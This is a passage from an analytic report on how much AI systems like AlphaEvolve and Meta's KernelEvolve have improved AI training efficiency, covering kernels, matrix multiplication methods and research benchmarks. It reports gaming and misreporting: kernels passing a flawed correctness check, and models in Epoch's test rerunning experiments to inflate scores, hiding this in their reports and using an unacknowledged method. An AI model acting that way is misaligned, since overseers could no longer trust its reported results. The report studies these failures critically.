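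Google DeepMind has published no figure for the area or power saved by the circuit changes. The first change removed unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already optimized, and TPU designers accepted it into an upcoming chip. The May 2026 update on *AlphaEvolve* reports that Google now uses the system regularly to design its next TPUs. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon.

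The same update mentions new cache replacement policies, the rules for choosing which data to discard when fast memory is full. AlphaEvolve found them in two days, while an earlier human effort had taken months. That saves engineering time, but the update doesn't report how much faster the new policies make anything run.

The update also reports faster training at other companies. At Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, AlphaEvolve made models that predict the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. Klarna's doubled training speed is more relevant because its model is a transformer, like most large language models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the system tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks on one of Klarna's largest training pipelines, doubled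 its throughput and improved the quality of the model. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected parts that took at least half of the total time, so a single minor kernel can't be responsible. Klarna's engineers credit "deep architectural rewrites", which suggests that the model now does different or less arithmetic for each training example. If so, at least some of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency.

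The baseline was Klarna's own pipeline, and we don't know how well its engineers had tuned it. Klarna's main business is payments, so its training code probably has more room for improvement than Google's training code for Gemini.

| AlphaEvolve result | What the figure measures | Baseline | Deployed? | Saving for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel, 23% faster | Running time on TPUs | Rule written by Google's experts | Yes | 1% of training time |
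| Scheduling rule | Capacity recovered across the fleet | Rule then in production | Yes | 0.7% of the fleet's resources |
| FlashAttention, 32% faster | Running time on GPUs in one configuration | Compiler's optimized code | Not stated | Unknown |
| TPU circuits | No figure published | Design that engineers had already optimized (first circuit) | Yes, in upcoming chips | Unknown |
| Cache policies, two days | Time needed to find them | Months of human effort | Not stated | Unknown |
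| Klarna's pipeline, 2-fold | Training throughput | Klarna's existing pipeline | Not stated | Half the training time of that model |

Only the first two rows describe a measured saving in a large company's production systems, and both are about 1%.

### Weak baselines

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow starting point makes it larger. Tools like AlphaEvolve can start from any program that runs and solves the problem, even badly (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025). The optimized program can therefore be much faster than the initial one and still be slower than the best existing code.

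Meta's kernel-writing system shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a search similar to AlphaEvolve's. A language model writes candidate kernels, and the system compiles them, compares their output with a reference version and times them. The next prompt includes measurements of what slowed each one down. For Meta's own MTIA chips, whose code is absent from the models' training data, the system also retrieves passages from hardware manuals. The headline speedups range from 1.25-fold to 17-fold over PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks.

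One kernel in that set computes a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence. Meta uses the operation to compress long histories of what users have done. PyTorch's ordinary function runs five kernels in turn, several of which only rearrange data in memory, while the generated version runs two. But engineers already knew they could treat the sequence as an image one pixel high and call PyTorch's better-optimized image function instead. The team timed the new kernel against both PyTorch functions.

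| Chip | Speedup over the ordinary function | Speedup over the known workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

On AMD's MI350, a 2.5-fold speedup falls to 6% for anyone who already used the workaround. The gain is largest on Meta's own chip, which has less mature libraries of ready-made kernels.

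Meta also published figures for entire models, which are more useful than those for single kernels. According to its engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026), new kernels raised the inference throughput of the advertising model Andromeda by more than 60% on Nvidia chips. The baseline already used the chip makers' libraries and PyTorch's compiler. On MTIA chips, the training throughput of another advertising model rose by more than 25%. Throughput is work per unit of time, so these gains cut the chip time for a given amount of work by at least 37.5% and 20%, respectively.

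Both savings are many times the 1% for Gemini, probably because the models are so different. Meta's advertising models depend on many unusual operations that standard libraries don't cover, and Meta runs so many models on so many kinds of chip that experts can't tune every combination by hand. Most of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication, which engineers have been tuning for years. Meta's figures are therefore good evidence that AI can find large savings in neglected code, but weak evidence about how much it can save in a frontier training run.

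A similar caution applies to the speedups reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic tests how much each model it releases can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

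Because the task stays the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. It doesn't imply that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a run like Beam's, which averaged 18%, could gain at most 5.6-fold from better kernels. At 40% utilization, the limit is 2.5-fold. A 52-fold gain from faster execution alone would require starting code that used less than 2% of the chip's capacity, which is quite possible for a small model. Claude may also have reduced the arithmetic or switched to a number format that the chip processes faster.

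The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold gain, and a person with a week might get much further. It shows how much less human effort this work now takes, not the most that people can achieve.

### A small share of the running time

Even a large speedup over a strong baseline saves little if the optimized code rarely runs. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve to eleven problems in computer systems research, including load balancing in mixture-of-experts models. These models spread their subnetworks, called experts, over many GPUs. When some experts receive much more work than others, the GPUs that hold them fall behind while other GPUs wait, so a rebalancing program copies the busy experts and reassigns them among the GPUs.

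The search began with a public program from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took 540 milliseconds to compute a new assignment. A private version from a leading AI laboratory, which was not available to the search, took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program balanced the load equally well in 3.7 milliseconds, making it about 146 times as fast as the public program and 5 times as fast as the private one.

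Neither ratio measures how much faster a model would serve its users, because both compare only the time taken by the rebalancing calculation. Suppose a service rebalances every ten minutes and stops working while it does. Replacing the private program would save 16 milliseconds in every 600 seconds, or 0.003%. Replacing the public one would save 0.09%. The true benefit could be higher if a faster program let the service rebalance more often and keep its GPUs more evenly loaded. Testing that would require a working service, but the team used a 168-line simulator.

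The reported ratio for this task also varies. The paper's text gives 5-fold, but its summary table gives 2-fold. A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives 13-fold over a proprietary program. It also reports three runs of each experiment with three search systems. With GPT-5 as the model, the systems' average scores on this task were 0.118, 0.127 and 0.134, and the human-designed program scored 0.127. The average run therefore did about as well as the human-designed program, which the 13-fold figure alone does not show.

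Successes also get more attention than failures. The searches brought no improvement on one of the follow-up's ten tasks, which was to find the cheapest way to move data between clouds. In the first paper, an attempt to compress a model's weights made the model's perplexity 14% worse at about the same size.

### Wrong output and exploited evaluators

The quickest way to speed up a program is to skip some of its work. An automated search will do this if the evaluator allows it, because the search keeps programs that score well, whether or not they are useful.

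In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers tried the kernels and found that some of the gains were false. One kernel with a very large claimed speedup was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened its tests and said it would revise the paper.

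Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley met the same problem in their own experiments. They used a language model to classify failures in 420 search records. The failures it identified included programs that exploited loopholes in the evaluator, ignored constraints such as response-time limits, or overfit, meaning they did well on the test cases that guided the search but poorly on new ones.

Overfitting can be common. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs that had done best during the search on programming-contest problems, this time using the contests' hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfit on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points. Google DeepMind guards against this by holding back half of the matrix shapes. Measuring the fleet after installation, as it did for the scheduler,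 is a stronger safeguard.

Some designs make wrong output less likely. AlphaEvolve's kernel search could change only how the kernel divided the matrices, so every candidate performed the same mathematical operation. The scheduling rule only ranked machines that Google's scheduler had already found suitable for a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it.

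A kernel written from scratch has no such protection. Requiring its output to match the reference exactly is often too strict, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. Meta's blog post describes its check as bitwise, but the paper specifies a tolerance of 0.05% plus a small absolute error for the convolution kernel. Such a tolerance is normal, but small errors could still accumulate over a long training run, so the safest evidence is a complete run whose loss follows the same curve as before.

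### Gains that don't transfer or last

Kernels are fast partly because they are specialized. Meta's convolution kernel was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's ordinary function on the shape the search had optimized it for. On a much wider shape that the team picked at random, it took about twice as long as the workaround. Meta therefore checks the shape first and falls back on the standard library wherever the generated kernel is slower. A company that changes the dimensions of its next model may use the fallback more often.

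The quoted speedup may also come from conditions that are rare in practice. The summary chart in *KernelEvolve* shows a 2.5-fold speedup for a component of an advertising model called InterFormer. The detailed results show speedups of 2.0 to 2.6 times for batches of up to 256 examples, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times for batches larger than 512. Meta's production systems use batches of 1,024, for which the kernel saves between 17% and 29% of the component's time, compared with the 60% that a 2.5-fold speedup would save.

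New chips cause a bigger loss because each generation has different memory sizes and instructions, so a kernel that suited the old chip may leave much of the new one idle. Meta's team writes that hardware generations change every 12 to 18 months and invalidate existing optimizations. Meta itself plans four generations of its MTIA chip in two years. AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini also depends on the TPU's memory and multiplication units, so Google may need to repeat the search for each new TPU.

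AI can repeat optimization work quickly, an advantage that speedup figures don't measure. The Meta team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one platform, and Meta reports that its system does such work in hours. The system can therefore produce kernels that nobody would have had time to write, and have them ready when a new chip arrives. But a new kernel for a new chip often only restores the utilization that the company had on the old chip. Adding up every speedup that a company announces over several years would count this replacement work as growth, so the total would be too high.

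## Judging algorithms and training methods found by AI

A faster kernel or scheduler carries out the same computation with less waste. AI systems have also looked for ways to change the computation itself, such as multiplying matrices in fewer steps or training an equally good model with fewer operations. These discoveries are harder to turn into actual compute savings, because an algorithm that needs fewer steps in theory can run no faster on a chip, and a training method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

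### How Strassen's method saves multiplications

Strassen's method needs seven block multiplications where the ordinary method needs eight. With matrices A and B each cut into four blocks, the ordinary method computes the top right block of the product as

C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂.

Strassen's method multiplies sums and differences of blocks instead. Two of its seven products are

P = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) and Q = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂.

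Adding P and Q gives C₁₂, because the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications for one block, so the saving comes from reusing the products in other blocks. P is also used in the bottom right block and Q in the top left. Seven products are enough because five of them are used in two blocks each.

Applying the method again inside the blocks compounds the saving, because each level of recursion multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8. A matrix 1,024 elements wide allows ten levels, and (7/8)¹⁰ is 0.26, so the full recursion needs about a quarter of the usual multiplications. For a matrix of width n, the number grows as n^2.807 instead of n³, where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. The recursion works only because the method never swaps the order of a product, since AB and BA are generally different for matrices.

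### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In every method of this type, each product multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the products. Finding a new method means finding the weights. A method for 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products has 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. Finding such weights is very hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying out the formulas.

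In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to search for matrix multiplication methods, treating the search as a game in which each move adds one product. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is no use for training neural networks. AlphaEvolve, which improves programs through a search loop, rewrote the code of a numerical optimizer that searches for the weights defining such a method. In 2025 this led to a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Strassen's 49 had been the general record for over half a century. Applied recursively, the new method lowers the exponent of the operation count from 2.807 to 2.792.

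Neural networks use real numbers, but the original 48-multiplication method uses complex ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the method could need 144 real multiplications, against 64 for the ordinary method. Other researchers soon avoided complex numbers while keeping the count at 48, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the number of other operations, mostly additions, to 204.

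| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Other operations | Exponent when applied recursively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 48 | 3 |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 198 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve's, as later improved | 48 | 204 | 2.792 |

When the matrix entries are single numbers, the ordinary method needs the fewest total operations, 112 against 252 for the newest method. Using fewer multiplications reduces the total work only when the entries are blocks, because multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. By operation count alone, one application of the 48-multiplication method beats the ordinary method for matrices at least 24 elements wide.

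The 48-multiplication method's advantage over Strassen's method is much smaller, since it saves one multiplication in 49, or 2%. Shmuel Winograd later found a version of Strassen's method with 15 additions instead of 18. If both methods recurse down to single numbers, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 6 × n^2.807 operations with Winograd's version and about 7.375 × n^2.792 with the 48-multiplication method. The 48-multiplication method therefore uses fewer operations only when n is above roughly a million. Storing the matrices in a converted form reduces the 7.375 to as little as 5.67, but this also helps Strassen's method.

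### Why fewer multiplications need not mean faster training

Operation counts weight additions and multiplications equally, but on an AI chip the extra additions in a method such as Strassen's can take far longer. A hypothetical chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and moves 3 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from memory would take 1.1 milliseconds to multiply two matrices of width 8,192 in the ordinary way. One level of Strassen's method would remove an eighth of that, or 0.14 milliseconds, but it would add 18 block additions, each of which reads two blocks of 34 megabytes and writes a third. Moving that data would take 0.6 milliseconds, more than four times the time saved.

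Programmers can avoid much of this traffic by combining the additions with the multiplications while the data are still in the chip's fast memory. This is one reason implementations differ so much in the matrix width at which Strassen's method has become faster than the ordinary method. But AI chips contain units that multiply small tiles of numbers and add up the results as they go, so the ordinary method's additions take no extra time. Strassen's extra additions have to run on slower general-purpose circuits elsewhere on the chip.

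Rounding errors are a further problem, because Strassen's method relies on large terms canceling exactly. Suppose all the entries are single numbers, with A₁₂ equal to 0, B₁₂ to 1 and B₂₂ to 1,000, so that the correct value of C₁₂ is A₁₁. Strassen's method computes B₁₂ − B₂₂, which is −999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, this rounds to −1,000. P is then −1,000 × A₁₁ and Q is 1,000 × A₁₁, so the method returns zero for C₁₂. Mathematicians can choose weights that reduce such errors, which is the aim of *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). A laboratory would still have to show that a long training run tolerates the remaining errors.

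A practical gain is still possible. DeepMind also had AlphaTensor score methods by their running time on a particular chip, and reported that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than standard ones on two chips of that period. But no leading AI company has reported using Strassen's method, or the matrix multiplication methods found by AlphaTensor or AlphaEvolve, in production training. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini still multiplies matrices in the ordinary way. For the 48-multiplication method, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* reports no measured speedup and leaves numerical experiments to future work. The best current estimate is that this method has contributed nothing to training efficiency.

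Theoretical progress can be even further from practical use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses an optimizer that AlphaEvolve helped design to prove that an exponent of 2.371177 is possible. The best known exponent in 1990 was just under 2.376, about 0.005 higher. Methods with exponents this low have such large constant factors that they would be slower than the ordinary method on any matrix a computer could store. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The proof overturned a standard assumption of the field, but for a list of a billion numbers it removes less than 2% of the steps, before counting the new method's overhead.

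### Inventing a training method

A new training method could improve efficiency far more than any of this. Halving the compute needed for a given capability would add 0.69 to log growth, as much as 69 separate savings of 1%. Gains from new methods also have no ceiling like the one on utilization. The question is whether AI systems can find such methods.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test in which Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the gains with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during post-training. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

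On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying methods it already knew. Epoch's full report gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye count as a failure to improve performance.

The models' own reports were more favorable. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those that scored well by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A laboratory that counted AI discoveries from such reports would overstate them. Someone therefore has to repeat the experiments, which offsets some of the labor the AI was meant to save.

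Fable 5 did not match the original score even when it was given the SDPO paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the test and had probably seen the paper in training, did not match it either. Astra scored highest, using a partial version of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results.

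The comparison is still harsh, because Epoch chose a human method that was already known to work, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. No human team attempted the same task with the same budget, so we don't know how often people would have reached 15%. The test also covers only one method. It is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce a strong new training method on demand, but weaker evidence about whether thousands of attempts would yield the few successes a laboratory needs.

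In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed target. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who had written the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

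The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the inconclusive results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the humans later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

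The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. That probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviews also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. But there were only two projects, and neither was chosen for its relevance to training efficiency.

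### Better experiments without new inventions

The most favorable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well a model chooses experiments. Each of its eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, has a numerical score to improve. The model under test describes an experiment but doesn't write the code. A fixed coding agent (Opus 4.8) runs the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and used the best of their attempts on each task as the standard.

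They then compared how much chip time the model and the experts needed to reach the same score. If an expert's best result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' runs cost $9,123, most of which paid for the experts' time.

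The factor of 2.3 applies to the search for an improvement. A laboratory whose experiments are 2.3 times as efficient can find the same training method with less than half the chip time, but the method saves no more compute once found. Since December 2025, the search efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

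Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models invented anything, by having Claude Fable 5 compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. Some submissions tuned an existing recipe, some combined known components, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned existing recipes and 8% modified a component. Both people and models did well in this setting by choosing and combining known techniques. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the short budget more than a limitation of AI.

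Model strength can't be the main explanation for the difference between TasteVal and the two failures. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues tested, but Opus 4.8, whose two papers were rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best experts.

The differences between the tasks matter more. TasteVal measures progress from a deliberately weak starting point, so known techniques can produce a large gain. Epoch started from a strong baseline that already used the known techniques, so further gains required something new. The human standard in TasteVal was the work of experts who had at most 120 hours on an unfamiliar task, whereas Epoch's was SDPO, a finished and successful piece of research. A model can do better than an expert working for a week and still fall well short of the best work a research community produces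 in a year.

Clear feedback also helps. Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by hiding the scoring function, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and because the scoring function wasn't hidden from the experts, 0.54 may understate how the model would compare with people under the same conditions. But the drop is consistent with the failures in the open-ended projects, where the agents had no score and had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough.

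Another weakness appears in both TasteVal and Epoch's test. The strongest human experts first measured how much a score varies between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This matters a great deal for a laboratory looking for gains of a few percent, because random variation can easily be as large as the gain.

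These results suggest that AI can already speed up the work of tuning and recombining training methods, but has not yet been shown to invent a major one. Much human progress also comes from tuning and recombining methods, so AI's contributions could still affect the efficiency trend. The size of the effect depends on how much these improvements help in large training runs.

### Training speed competitions

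The best public record of such gains comes from competitions to train a small model as quickly as possible. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 successive records. Four of those records are credited to an AI system alongside a human, and involved faster kernels, better communication between chips and changes to the training schedule. One of the systems also found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months, which no human contributor had noticed. All four records made fairly modest changes to known techniques, as did many records credited only to humans in the same period.

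The competition's optimizer track isolates the training method, because contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and a few other settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving this task to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for two weeks. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists Claude Fable 5 as the best, with 2,726 steps, 9% fewer than the same human entry. The score doesn't include the time each step takes, so an optimizer that does more arithmetic per step could have a smaller advantage in practice.

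The best-known demonstration is by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In March 2026 he let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. The agent repeatedly made a change, trained the model briefly, and kept the change if the loss improved. About 20 of roughly 700 changes helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

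In this experiment, the changes the agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. That is encouraging for transfer, but both models are tiny by current standards. Some of the gain came from correcting oversights in Karpathy's code, including a missing multiplier that had made the model's attention too diffuse and a lack of regularization on some of its parameters. A frontier laboratory has probably fixed most such problems in its own code already, so the same search would find less there.

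Karpathy expects the approach to work at the frontier anyway. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he describes groups of agents tuning small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He concedes that this is much more complex at scale. The agent had only 630 lines of code to work on, and a frontier laboratory's training code is orders of magnitude longer. Testing is also more expensive. Tests on a small model can rule out hundreds of bad ideas overnight, but only a large run can show whether a surviving idea still helps at that size. Prime Intellect, by contrast, says it has no strong conviction that methods from its speedruns would scale or be used in real training.

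Ideas from speedruns can reach frontier models. The third NanoGPT record introduced Muon, an optimizer invented by human researchers. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it to train those models, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's. No company has reported doing the same with a method that an AI system found in a speedrun.

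## Comparing the savings with a year of efficiency progress

Two of the AI-made savings have measurements from a frontier developer's production systems. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% and recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centers. If we express these savings and the yearly efficiency trend as log growth, we can convert each saving into days of ordinary progress.

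### Savings in days

Cutting a run's time by 1% gives a log gain of −ln(0.99), or 0.010. Recovering 0.7% of capacity adds 0.007, for a total of 0.017. Ho and colleagues estimated a 6-fold yearly gain for the most capable models, which is log growth of 1.79 a year, or 0.0049 a day. At that rate, the two savings equal about 3.5 days of progress. If efficiency grows only 3-fold a year, log growth is 1.10 a year, or 0.0030 a day, and the savings equal 5.7 days.

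The yearly rate is uncertain, but the two savings are small across a wide range of estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who was lead author on both the 3-fold and the 6-fold estimates, guesses that the rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Across that interval, the two savings are worth 1.6 to 9 days of progress.

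The table also converts some larger gains as if a frontier laboratory could get them in full. The Karpathy and Meta results come from very different models, so their rows are hypothetical.

| Saving | Log gain | Days at 6-fold a year | Days at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel, 1% of training time | 0.010 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Google's scheduler, 0.7% of resources | 0.007 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Karpathy's agent, 11% less time to match GPT-2 | 0.115 | 23 | 38 |
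| Meta's advertising model, 25% more training throughput | 0.223 | 45 | 74 |
| Any method that halves training compute | 0.693 | 141 | 230 |

Raising the log growth of the 6-fold trend by a tenth, to about 7.2-fold a year, would take about 18 more savings of 1% every year. Doubling the log growth, to 36-fold a year, would take about 178 more, or one every two days.

The comparison favors AI in two ways. First, the 0.7% saving covers everything Google runs in its data centers, and the share that went to AI training could be close to zero. Without that saving, the total is 2 days. Second, neither saving raises capability per FLOP, so it is fairer to compare them with the growth of effective compute than with the 6-fold trend. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows roughly 11-fold a year, and at that rate the two savings are worth 2.6 days.

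The comparison also understates the savings, because it counts only those that a company chose to publish figures for. Google DeepMind gives no figures for the TPU circuits or the cache policies, and developers have good reason to hide their most valuable results. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. We can't know how much is missing, but if Google had ten undisclosed savings for each of the two it disclosed, all of the same size, the total would still be only 38 days of progress.

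### Is the trend a sum of small gains?

If a year's 6-fold efficiency gain comes from nearly 200 improvements of 1% each, AlphaEvolve's kernel is a typical contribution, and AI could produce much of the trend by making many more like it. If the gain comes from a few large discoveries instead, small savings will never matter much.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, frequently of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of 2-fold and occasionally of 10-fold. Ten 1.2-fold improvements multiply to about 6-fold. When efficiency grows 6-fold a year, one 1.2-fold improvement is worth 37 days of progress, 18 times as much as the Gemini kernel.

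The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025 and have since revised. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function improved efficiency 1.17-fold, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold, the AdamW optimizer 1.67-fold over plain gradient descent, and moving the normalization step 1.87-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

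These gains shrank when the team combined them. The separate gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. (Measuring the combined gain from individual training curves, instead of lines fitted across model sizes, gives 2.7-fold.) The team's explanation is that modern components work well together, so replacing just one with an older version does extra damage. An inventory of AI-found training methods could have the same problem. If each method's gain is measured separately, adding the logs of those gains may overstate what a laboratory gets from using all the methods.

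The team then looked for improvements that become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained modern transformers, early transformers and LSTMs, the networks that led language modeling before transformers, in a range of sizes. For each family they fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The team found an α of 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for early ones and 0.067 for LSTMs.

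An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at around 3 × 10¹⁶, and the team extrapolates that it was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Modern and early transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent α, so the components researchers added after 2017 give roughly the same modest gain at any scale.

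The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally. According to the MIT team's formula, switching to the newer rule barely improves efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP but improves it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

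At that scale, the team estimates a total improvement of 3,360-fold over LSTMs.

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Compute-optimal training | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The last row includes a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which the team took from earlier research instead of measuring.

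The total is uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that the team extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments and did not test better data experimentally. Changing the difference between the two values of α by a quarter in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930-fold. But the two large changes accounted for close to 90% of the gain in that version as well. They still account for most of the gain when the team varies its assumptions, so the trend in pretraining up to 2023 was probably not a sum of small gains.

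A trend of this kind can continue even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose developers keep training the same type of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, while its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with the MIT team's earlier figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but the same inventions would have given only a 155-fold gain with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

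### What may have changed since 2023

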